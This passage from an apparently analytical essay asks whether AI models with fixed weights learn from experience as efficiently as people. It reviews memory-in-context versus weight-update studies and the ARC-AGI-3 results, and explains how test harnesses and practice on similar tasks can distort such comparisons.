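| Measure the learning gain in successive models | Starting scores rise, but the gain from experience doesn't | The gain rises too |
| Add experience and notes until scores level off | Scores stop below people's, at the same level in larger models | Scores reach people's, or the level keeps rising |
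| Compare expert-written with self-written notes | Excellent notes leave a gap that newer models don't close | Excellent notes close the gap |
| Give the same experience as notes and as weight updates | Weight updates beat the best notes at equal cost | Notes do as well or better |
| Use tasks created after training ended | Models fail at new kinds of task that people can learn | Models learn them as efficiently as people |

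Newer models don't always learn more from experience. In the June experiments by Asawa and colleagues, experience closed 25.4% of the available gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19.5% for the newer and more expensive Opus 4.7, both with their full history in context. That difference is barely larger than its margin of error. The drop was clearer for Google's models, from 16.4% for Gemini 3 Flash to 6.2% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. But in the game Earthborne Rangers, frontier models didn't measurably improve with practice in July, and by October they improved substantially. This more recent evidence counts against a fundamental limit, although it comes from a single game.

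**Where scores level off.** Suppose a model scores 12 after 10 games, 14 after 20, 15 after 40 and 15.5 after 80. Each doubling of experience adds half as many points as the one before, so the scores are approaching 16. If a skilled person scores 20, the model falls short, but this shows a limit only for this model with this harness. It would support a limit on fixed weights if scores still leveled off near 16 with larger models, longer contexts and better notes. The task sequences that Asawa and colleagues used and the current Earthborne Rangers series are both too short to show where the newest models stop improving.

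**Expert notes.** In Earthborne Rangers, more and less concrete strategy guides helped by different amounts, so this test needs more than one set of expert notes. Since September, Epoch AI has analyzed the effect of a guide internally instead of publishing it in interactive charts, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much good notes would help the newest models.

Direct comparisons favor notes under some conditions and weight updates under others. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) compared the two as ways for an agent acting in a physical or simulated environment to keep its experience. Giving the agent relevant memories in context raised its success rate by 34 percentage points with identical weights, while four versions that had absorbed experience into their weights all stayed close to the baseline. The researchers hadn't planned the identical-weights comparison in advance. In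 their planned main comparison, memory in context led by 23 points, but the two systems also differed in their training.

*Route to Remember* (2026) found that memory trained into a model's weights worked better than search for recent material but worse for older material. On the newest material, trained memory scored 59.9, while a search that retrieved the five most relevant records scored 47.8. Search took the lead after roughly 20 sessions, and on material 80 sessions old it scored 40.1, compared with 32.4 for trained memory. The model with trained memory also invented specific salaries and body weights that never appeared in the data. A system could use both methods, training on recent sessions and searching for older ones.

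These results don't show that weight updates necessarily perform worse. *Route to Remember* also found that the training objective and the practice questions mattered more than the size of the memory, so a better training method might have changed the result. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Yao and colleagues in which agents did better when they stored their reflections in weights rather than as text. The advantage was larger on unfamiliar types of question, as one would expect if training helped the agents generalize.

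Xu and colleagues propose a fairer test. Four copies of a model would see each concept separately, then combine the concepts in new ways. One copy would search its past experience, one would search summaries of rules, one would train on the experience, and one would do both. All four would get the same examples and the same total computing power. This would be the most informative of the five tests if it were run on a frontier model over months of work.

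ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case so far of a gap on new tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every environment. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The Decoder reported that the benchmark's creators took scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI remained from human-like adaptability.

ARC Prize had also expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than models, but GPT-6 Astra proved that wrong within six months of the launch, with its weights fixed. The early scores were accurate and the gap was as large as possible, but it was not fundamental. Size alone wouldn't show whether an equally large gap in another kind of learning would close as quickly or last.

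### Poor tests and rehearsed tasks

A low score can result from how researchers ran the test. If ARC Prize had published only the lower of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, people might have blamed fixed weights for a shortfall that a different harness almost eliminated. Before calling a gap fundamental, researchers should try several harnesses, give the model enough time to reason, and let it store its experience in the form it uses best.

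Researchers should also check that people can learn the task from the same feedback the models get. In the disease studies that Asawa and colleagues used, no system found the hidden pattern, and some correlations seemed to mislead the models. Experts judged the task learnable after reviewing its design, but they didn't work through the whole series themselves. If skilled epidemiologists also failed, we would learn little about language models from the result.

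High scores need a different check, which is whether the model trained on similar tasks. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 puzzle games, many with keys and doors. In a new game, the model may try the key on the door at once, while a person who has never played such games needs ten actions to discover what the key does. The model uses less experience in the new game because it had less to learn. Its success still refutes any claim that a model with fixed weights can't do the task, but it doesn't show that the model would learn as quickly in a workplace unlike anything in its training.

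If a task was created after training ended, the model can't have memorized the answers, but it may have practiced the same kind of task. Researchers could check for this by testing the model on progressively less familiar tasks. Suppose people scored 80, 78 and 75 on three sets of games, each less like the model's training than the last. If the model scored 95, 90 and 40, much of its lead on the first two sets would come from practice. If it scored 95, 93 and 90, practice on similar games would be a poor explanation for its lead. The developer is in the best position to run this experiment because outsiders usually don't know which games the model trained on.
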